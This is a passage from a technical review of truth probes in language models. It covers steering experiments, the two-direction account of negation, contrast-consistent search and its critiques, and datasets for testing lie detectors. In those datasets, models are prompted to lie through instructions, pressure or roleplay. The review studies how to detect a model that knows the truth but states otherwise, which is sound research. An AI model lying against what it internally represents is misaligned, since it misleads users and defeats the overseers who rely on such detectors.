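Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires that a probe direction affect the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark tested this for their probe directions by giving the model two labeled examples, then a statement giving a Spanish translation, followed by "This statement is:". While the model processed the statement, they added the probe direction to its activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

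They made these changes at the end of the statement, where they had earlier found activations that influence the model's answer. To find them, they ran the 13B model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from the same sentence with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing an activation over the last word or the period noticeably shifted the answer towards "TRUE".

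Let D be the average probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of the shift on false statements is then

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as genuine true ones. The calculation is reversed for true statements. Each cell below gives the effect on false statements first and on true statements second.

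| Training set | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

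On the 13B model, the difference-of-means probe had a much larger effect than the logistic regression probe, although both classified the translations about equally well. A direction learned from cities changed the model's judgment of Spanish vocabulary, so the model seems to use something the two subjects share.

Two results fit this pattern less well. Adding "smaller than" made the probes more accurate on translations but weakened their effect on the 13B model's answers, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. The difference of means from "likely" had a large effect, although it classified truth poorly. For false statements on the 70B model, its effect was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for cities. Marks and Tegmark suspect the reason is that truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where true statements tend to be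 less probable, would help show which one the model was using.

### Two truth directions

The plots suggested two overlapping features but didn't say exactly when a probe would fail. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a simple equation for this. They used the city and translation statements together with four topics from the True-False dataset, and paired each topic with a negated version. They then approximated the activation of each statement as

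activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset. The truth label τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also points from false to true for affirmative statements, but its sign flips under negation. Putting the four combinations into the equation gives each kind of statement's position relative to μ:

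| Statement | τ | p | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| False, affirmative | −1 | +1 | −(t_G + t_P) |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| False, negated | −1 | −1 | −(t_G − t_P) |

If a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements alone, its direction is the first row minus the second, w = 2(t_G + t_P). Negated statements separate along t_G − t_P instead. A true negated statement therefore gets the score

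w · (t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

and a false one gets the same score with the opposite sign. The cross terms cancel, so the result doesn't depend on the angle between the two directions. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If they are equally long, both kinds average zero and the probe falls to chance. If t_P is longer, the ranking inverts.

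Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P. Relative to their datasets' means, true statements then average t_G and false ones average −t_G, so the difference between them is w = 2t_G. This direction ranks true statements above false ones, among both affirmative and negated statements, as long as t_G and t_P are roughly perpendicular, as they were in the model Bürger and colleagues studied.

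A few counterexamples may not be enough, as in the two-dimensional example, because they would leave most of t_P in the probe direction. This may be why the small share of negated sentences in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test helped so little, though the equation applies only loosely to their classifier, which was a neural network.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Projecting affirmative and negated statements together onto t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 families.

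They also built a classifier from t_G, with a separate adjustment for polarity because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. On held-out topics it was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression trained on the same balanced statements and 92.2% for a difference-of-means probe. So once the training set was balanced, accounting for t_P did not improve accuracy on new topics. On the number comparisons, the new classifier scored 98% and 99%, while logistic regression scored 90% and 92%. It also correctly classified about 94% of clear-cut answers in role-play scenarios.

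### Could t_G be a mixture?

The data behind t_G contain only a few kinds of variation, so t_G may be a sum of several features. Suppose a model represents truth along a direction u, and also has a direction v that points from false to true in English and from true to false in French. A probe trained only on English would learn u + v. By the same algebra, it would perform at chance on French statements if u and v were equally long, and its predictions would invert if v were longer. Balancing affirmative and negated statements would not reveal this, just as adding affirmative topics doesn't reveal t_P.

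Some evidence counts against this particular example. Bürger and colleagues translated 50 statements from each dataset into German, and their classifier was only a few percentage points less accurate on them than on the English ones. It also worked on "and" and "or" statements that were not in its training set. But no one can test every possible change, and Bürger and colleagues accept that other kinds of statement could reveal more structure.

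When they removed t_G and t_P from the activations for city statements, a new probe could still separate true statements from false ones. A direction learned this way from affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics, so the remaining cue was specific to cities. This is a reason to train on equal numbers of statements from several topics, as well as on both polarities.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a mechanism by which a model trained only to predict text could develop a general truth direction. It fits Azaria and Mitchell's reasoning about what tends to follow a false sentence. If true statements usually appear with other true ones, and false with false, a model can predict later text better by tracking whether earlier statements were true. They reproduced this in a one-layer toy transformer.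 It memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. They also report experiments on pretrained models that support the pattern. If large models learn truth in this way, the direction would reflect which claims appear together in text, so widely repeated errors might well end up on the "true" side.

### Negation across models and layers

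The equation predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will recover on negated ones wherever t_G is longer than t_P. Bao and colleagues tested this transfer in eight Llama models, though they were asking whether the failure on negation came from the probe or the model. For each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements, tested them on the negated versions, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

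| Models | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues concluded that less capable models lack a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probe. The threshold of 0.5 is generous, since a probe at 0.55 would have little practical use. A failure to transfer also doesn't show that the model has no general truth direction. In Bürger and colleagues' account, the direction can be present, but t_P can outweigh it in a probe trained without negated sentences.

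Whether a probe works on negated statements depends on the layer as much as the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on the city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the negated ones. Probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated statements but were almost perfect on affirmative statements. From the middle layers on, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

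Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variation along each direction, which is roughly proportional to |t_G|² and |t_P|² when the directions are at right angles. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.1 for t_G and 0.38 for t_P, so the equation predicts the inversion they saw. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used for a closely related model, both were about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, and that studies of a single layer can mislead.

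This pattern does not explain the original negation failure, which occurred in the last nine layers of LLaMA-30b. If LLaMA-30b behaved like Llama-3.1-8B, t_G should have dominated in those layers. LLaMA-30b is an older model and the original classifier was non-linear, but nobody has shown which difference matters.

### Harder tasks and explicit instructions

A model can judge a city statement by recalling a fact, but it has to work out whether many other claims are true. Poulis and colleagues built harder tasks from the same city knowledge, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". They also wrote arithmetic statements with one, two or three operations, in which false answers differ from the correct one by at most ten.

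At layer 25, a probe trained on single-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred well to the city statements, their negations and their conjunctions, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But transfer to harder tasks was poor. A probe trained on statements that count two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on those lists scored 0.82, so the simpler probe missed some usable information. In further tests, most of the difficulty already appeared with lists of three. In arithmetic, probes trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three.

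These results are harder to interpret than the ones on negation, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the questions. If the model hadn't worked out that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13, a probe could not detect whether it judged the statement true or false. The model could also know where each city is and still fail to keep count. The harder statements are also longer, which could contribute to the poor transfer.

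They then kept the statements the same but put "Is the following correct?" before each one and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the final colon. For the simple city tasks, the new probe directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes trained on plain statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers. However, transfer from arithmetic to the city tasks improved, and the average AUROC for one-operation sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

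When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for plain statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, the directions changed less than with the question and "Answer:" together, and transfer did not improve. This may be because the model prepares its reply at "Answer:", so a probe there could partly detect the coming "yes" or "no". The truth label, the model's belief and its output usually agree on such easy statements, so the experiment can't separate them.

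### Rewording the sentences

The tests described so far apply a probe trained on one kind of sentence to another kind. Haller and colleagues instead trained new probes on sentences they had negated, translated or otherwise altered. They used more than 2,000 probes on ten models. They tested the True-False dataset and questions from three question-answering benchmarks, with each question joined to a correct or incorrect answer.

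The paper measures robustness as the slope of AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative slope means that separation declines faster as the text becomes less familiar. On the True-False dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for non-linear ones. Across models, it ranged from −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The largest model was the least robust by this measure, in contrast to Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transfer better on larger models. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives both −1.76 and −0.53 for the same type of probe and model on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

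Negation barely changed the AUROC of the non-linear probe on the True-False dataset. A new probe could separate true from false negated sentences about as well as affirmative ones, so Haller and colleagues attribute the original failure on negated sentences to the trained classifier. This fits Bürger and colleagues' equation, in which true and false negated statements also separate well, but along t_G − t_P. Translation into French or Spanish reduced the AUROC markedly even though it did not measurably raise perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. Errors from the machine translation model used could have added to the decline.

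Haller and colleagues also checked what the model knew, which Marks and Tegmark had not done, by repeating the MMLU test with only the questions that the model answered correctly in the standard format. The AUROC was higher on these questions, as expected if the rest included facts the model didn't know. But it fell at least as steeply when the wording changed, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. Keeping only facts that a model can state in one wording therefore does not guarantee that a probe will classify them correctly in another.

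## Contrast pairs without truth labels

Most of the probes described so far learned from truth labels. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* warns that these labels may bias a probe towards predicting what people would mark as correct, which could differ from what the model believes. The difference could matter for any question that people often get wrong, though it hardly matters for the location of Denver.

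*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels. A model that learns by imitating people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues thought human supervision might become less effective as models moved into more complex subjects. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), replaces the labels with the logical rule that the answer to a clear yes-no question can't be both "yes" and "no". CCS therefore uses coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, as a training signal.

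### From a question to a pair

To make a contrast pair, a researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true, but the researcher doesn't have to know which.

Burns and colleagues built such pairs from ten existing datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and reading comprehension. For a film review, the two endings were "positive" and "negative". In many of these pairs, "true" therefore means that the ending fits the text before it, rather than that it states a fact about the world.

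The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. A probe that detected only the last word could satisfy the rule perfectly while answering "yes" to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, subtracting each group's average activation from the activation of every text in that group. Both groups then average zero, so a linear probe can't score one group higher than the other on average.

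Normalising works only if the correct answers vary. If the answer to every question were "yes", every "yes" text would be true, and the subtraction would remove the effect of truth along with the effect of the last word. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the correct answers in each dataset, which required labels even though training the probe did not.

### The loss

The probe converts its score for each text into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. The loss for the pair is

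loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when the probe gives one of the texts a probability of zero. For the question about cats, four probes might give these results:

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
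| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inverted | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Both terms are necessary, because a probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy the consistency term but not the confidence term, and one that always output 0 would do the reverse. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points, minimising the average loss over all pairs each time, and keep the version with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for the good probe.

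The inverted probe has the same loss as the good one, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, which can never be below 50%. They also suggested a way to choose between the readings without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, joining them with "and" should produce a false statement, and joining them with "or" should produce a true one. They did not report a test of this, and researchers still tend to use labels to choose the direction. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinated answers, uses its training labels to do this for the CCS score.

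### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models. They compared CCS with each model's own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, and with logistic regression trained on the labels. The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
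|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS was more accurate than the models' own answers on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. Logistic regression was much more accurate than CCS, so CCS failed to capture a lot of usable information. The results were weak for GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the decoder-only design of most current chat models.

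A further experiment tested whether CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. Burns and colleagues started the prompt with a series of absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. The results were similar when the answers at the start were correct, so the gap may show only that the model had trouble with an unusual prompt, not that it represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

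A test on product reviews gives better evidence that CCS doesn't just recover the model's output. Burns and colleagues moved the label to the middle of the prompt, before the review, so that the last token was no longer the answer. CCS was 93.7% accurate on a version of DeBERTa whose own outputs were only 71.6% accurate.

### Any binary property can minimise the loss

The case for CCS depends on the claim that few properties other than truth have the required consistency. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that any binary variable should have the same consistency. For example, a review that is "short" is not "long", so a probe for length could meet the requirement as well as a probe for truth.

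Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned this objection into a proof. Take any property that each question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term is [min(h, 1 − h)]², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss can't be negative, so this probe has the lowest possible loss. Its output for each question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h, so it indicates whether the number of letters is even.

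Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. A researcher can make a trained probe give a different set of answers by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ for each question where the two sets disagree. The good probe's values of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses its answer. The consistency term is still 0.01, because the sum of the two probabilities was 0.1 above 1 and is now 0.1 below it.

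The swap does change the confidence term under the original formula, from 0.04 to 0.01, because that formula measures how close the probabilities are to 0 but not how close they are to 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The term is then 0.01 before and after the swap, and the total loss stays at 0.02. A researcher can therefore reverse the answers to any set of questions without changing the corrected loss.

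Without truth labels, every binary property of the questions fits the training data perfectly, whereas labels would rule out any property that doesn't match them. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a CCS score is the model's internal estimate of a statement's truth, although this reading is common and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) repeats it.

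The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The model may not represent the number of letters, or a linear probe may be unable to read it. Which property the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and that depends on the model and on how the researcher wrote the pairs.

### Adding a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by changing the pairs. In their first experiment, they used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. The probes' accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

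This can happen even though both texts in a pair end with the same word. For example, one entry of the activation might reflect whether the label is "positive" or "negative", and do so more strongly after "Banana" than after "Shed".

| Added word | Before normalising: "positive" text, "negative" text | After normalising: "positive" text, "negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Shed | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

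The "positive" texts average 2 and the "negative" texts average −2. Subtracting these averages removes the label's overall effect but leaves opposite signs for the two added words. A probe that uses this entry can be perfectly consistent and confident, but it will classify every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction, since ordinary datasets don't have random nouns at the end of their prompts. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. CCS and the simpler label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, a single mention of her opinion didn't produce this pattern, but several repetitions did.

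These pairs are consistent with three explanations of what the probe detected. It may have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that it could equally have detected whether the final label was the same word Alice had used. It might also have tracked the expected continuation, because the prompt suggests that the answer will agree with hers.

The examples in the third experiment showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. The experiment never stated her opinion on the passage in question. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer. Keeping only the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues do, would produce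 a single answer here, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to be right.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried natural changes to the prompt, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt but improved when they added instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. They argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. This standard may be too strict, since Poulis and colleagues found that an explicit question changes how a model represents truth, and the instructions could have led the model to assess the answers more carefully. But a researcher without labels couldn't tell which prompt worked better.

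### Pairs of plain sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on the scientific facts and company statements from the True-False dataset, each paired with its negation. These pairs match the logic of CCS more directly. On LLaMA-30b, linear probes reached a very low loss of 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was 53% to 56%. The scoring method makes 50% the minimum, so Levinstein and Herrmann considered this no better than chance. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can fit almost any set of answers to a few hundred pairs, which may explain the low loss.

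Levinstein and Herrmann also trained small neural networks in place of linear probes. At two of the three layers, these networks learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation, even though the activations had been normalised. Subtracting the average hides the negation from a linear probe, but a non-linear probe can still use other differences between the groups, such as their shape. This experiment, like their retest of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, covered only the last nine layers, so CCS might have done better in earlier layers.

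### How much the pairs contribute

Much of the success of CCS may come from the pairs rather than the loss. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. This method doesn't use consistency or confidence, yet it averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. The subtraction cancels most of what the two texts share, such as the subject of the review, so truth is more likely to stand out. Later researchers also subtracted activations from matched texts, but made the pairs with honest and dishonest instructions.

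*How well do truth probes generalise* compared eight training methods, including CCS, across 18 datasets on Llama-2-13b-chat. The methods differed little on average, though those that used labels appeared to do somewhat better. Probes trained on Burns and colleagues' tasks generally transferred better than those trained on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements.

In a replication on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, untrained linear probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better of each probe's two readings explains little of this, since it would raise guessing on 400 questions only from 50% to about 52%. The correct and incorrect answers must therefore differ so strongly in the activations that many random directions can separate them. CCS still did clearly better, but random probes are a fairer baseline than 50%, and Farquhar and colleagues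 adopted them.

The same replication trained a series of CCS probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 probes. On UnifiedQA, for example, it fell from 92% for the first to 91% for the second. So CCS finds only one of many directions that work. By contrast, removing the single difference-of-means direction reduced the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression to about 50%.

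When two groups of activations are far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate them and give almost the same answers, so this result doesn't mean that the model has 20 kinds of truth. It does make CCS a poor choice for experiments that delete or shift the model's representation of truth, because most of the information would remain in other directions. It also leaves open which property defines the two groups.

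### A feature shared across datasets

The strongest argument for CCS is that its probes transfer across datasets. Probes trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A single probe trained on all the datasets together reached 71.5%, and the replication also found that sharing one probe reduced accuracy only slightly. Neither a preference for "yes" nor a cue found only in film reviews could explain this transfer.

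Transfer shows that CCS often finds something the datasets have in common. It can't show that this is the model's belief, because the datasets share other things too. Their answer keys all reflect human judgment, so the correct answer is usually also the one a competent person would give. Burns and colleagues also normalised each new dataset separately, which requires a batch of pairs from that dataset before the probe can be used on it.

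Questions that people often get wrong are a better test of whether CCS detects truth or popular opinion. Burns later worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on a newer label-free method, which they describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation* as competitive with training on human labels. The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), reports that the new method was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. CCS was 63.0% accurate, even with the best layer and the better of its two readings. On school mathematics problems, the new method scored 77.0% and CCS 67.0%. CCS's low score on TruthfulQA is consistent with it partly detecting popular opinion, but its weak results on mathematics suggest that it also has more general problems.

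Additional rules of logic might exclude distractions like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would isolate the model's own beliefs. A model that predicts text well probably also represents what various people and political groups believe, and these beliefs can be consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many such sets of beliefs. If there were only a few, a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own.

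### Sentences whose truth nobody knows

Training without labels lets researchers use a wider range of sentences, including forecasts, unsolved problems and other unlabeled questions that Herrmann and Levinstein's rule excludes. They still can't check whether the probe classifies these correctly.

The other half of their rule is that the model should have a true belief about the sentence. Without labels, the model still needs a belief, but the belief can be false because there is no label for it to contradict. Burns and colleagues add that the model must actively evaluate whether the text is true while processing it, and they say it isn't clear when this happens.

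The method can't indicate when a model has no belief about a question. The confidence term penalises an answer of 0.5, so training pushes the probe towards a firm "yes" or "no" even on whether the Milky Way has an odd number of stars. Burns and colleagues didn't check question by question whether the models had the answers. Their evidence that the activations contained the answers was the accuracy of logistic regression, which can't be measured on questions without labels.

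## Statements the model wrote or answered itself

The most direct way to test a model's knowledge is to ask it questions. Its replies can also serve as training text. A correct and an incorrect reply to the same question give a truth probe one example of each class, and a reply that contradicts the model's usual answer can serve as an example of a lie.

### Keeping the questions a model answers correctly

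Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used this check to build Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 honest and lying answers for testing lie detectors. They started from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to remove questions whose listed answer was wrong or not the only correct one. The model under test then answered each question twice, first with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and then with one that encouraged lying. The prompts that encouraged lying included direct instructions, pressure and roleplay.

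Cooney and colleagues kept a question only if the model also answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. Without this filter, a wrong answer after a lying prompt could be a mistake. But the filter only checks the model's answer in a neutral conversation, not in the one where it is prompted to lie. A roleplay prompt might lead the model to adopt its character's beliefs, and then a false answer would not be a lie under the paper's definition. For this reason, Cooney and colleagues treat Varied Deception mainly as a way to compare detectors.

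Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses produced by four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liars' Bench defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. This definition includes false beliefs, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a model held that belief, the filter for Varied Deception would instead remove the question, because the model's neutral answer would be wrong.

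The other difference is that the definition asks for consistency, while a single correct answer could be a guess.

### Guessing on four-option questions

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions with four options each. The model knows the answer to 600 of them and gives it 90% of the time. On the other 400 it picks an option at random every time, so it is right on a quarter of its attempts. The researcher can ask each question once, or ask it five times and require at least four correct answers or all five. The chance of guessing at least four out of five correctly is

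5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ = 16/1024 ≈ 1.6%

and the chance of guessing all five is 1/1024, or about 0.1%.

| Rule for keeping a question | Known facts kept, of 600 | Guesses kept, of 400 | Guesses as a share of the questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked once | 540 | 100 | 16% |
| Correct at least four times out of five | 551 | 6 | 1% |
| Correct all five times | 354 | 0.4 | 0.1% |

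Asking each question once leaves a training set in which the model guessed the answer to about one question in six. On those questions, the model has no belief that distinguishes the correct answer from the others, so a wrong answer under pressure doesn't contradict what it believes. Requiring five correct answers removes almost all the guesses but also 246 of the 600 known facts. Allowing one wrong answer works much better in this example.

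The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, which may be far from true. If the model guesses by always picking the first option, or the one with the most familiar wording, it will repeat the same guess five times. About 100 guesses would then pass even the strictest rule. Shuffling the options would expose a bias toward the first position but not a bias toward familiar wording. Repeating a question also adds no information if the prompt stays the same and the model always chooses the most probable next token.

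Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing questions that are hard to guess. The TriviaQA questions in Varied Deception have no list of options. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sorted 24 kinds of fact by how easy they are to guess and whether they have one clear answer. There are only about 200 capital cities, for example, but billions of people someone could be married to. They chose four kinds: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author.

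### Knowledge that does not appear in the answers

Gekhman and colleagues were interested in the opposite error, where a model has the information but doesn't produce the correct answer. They define knowledge by how well a score based on the model ranks candidate answers to the same question:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

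K is close to an AUROC calculated separately for each question, except that a tie counts as a failure. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while an internal score can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

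| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating the answer | Probability of judging the answer correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
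| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

A filter that required a correct answer would almost certainly have removed this question, since the model usually answers "BMW". The probe still ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, but K shows only that it can order answers to the same question. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so a researcher who used it to classify each answer as true or false would reject all six.

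For the full study, Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 test questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and used another language model to grade them against a reference answer. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, they added it. The probe had a higher average K than any of three external scores for all three models and all four kinds of fact. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, a difference equivalent to 0.70 versus 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

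On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. With only six candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random score would often put the correct answer first. But the spouse questions averaged more than 200 graded answers each, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the cases among them. A filter may therefore miss information in the activations even when each question is repeated 1,000 times.

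On average, the models' greedy answers, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, were correct on 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this modestly, to 23.7%.

### How Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model could answer, although they tested it on questions the models often got wrong. They started with 2,000 training questions for each model, 500 for each kind of fact, and kept only those where the model's greedy answer matched the reference. They used that answer as the correct example. For the incorrect example, they sampled more answers to the same question with high randomness and picked a wrong one. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, using the model's activations on the question and answer together.

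The restriction is meant to remove a confound. If a researcher labels a model's answers as correct or incorrect without it, most of the correct ones come from questions the model usually gets right, and most of the incorrect ones from questions it usually gets wrong. A probe could fit these labels by detecting which kind of question was asked, without distinguishing a correct answer from an incorrect one. It would then be no use for ranking "Volvo" against "BMW" as answers to the same question. When each question supplies both a correct and an incorrect answer, the question alone no longer predicts the label. Gekhman and colleagues did not test how much worse a probe would do without the restriction.

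Their method leaves other differences between the two classes. The correct example is the model's greedy answer, and the incorrect one comes from more random sampling, so the labels also roughly track how probable an answer is. The probe must have detected more than probability, because it ranked answers better than the probabilities did and sometimes ranked first an answer that the model almost never generates. The correct examples also match the wording of the reference answers, and Gekhman and colleagues later added reference answers to the test candidates, so favoring that style of name could also have helped the probe.

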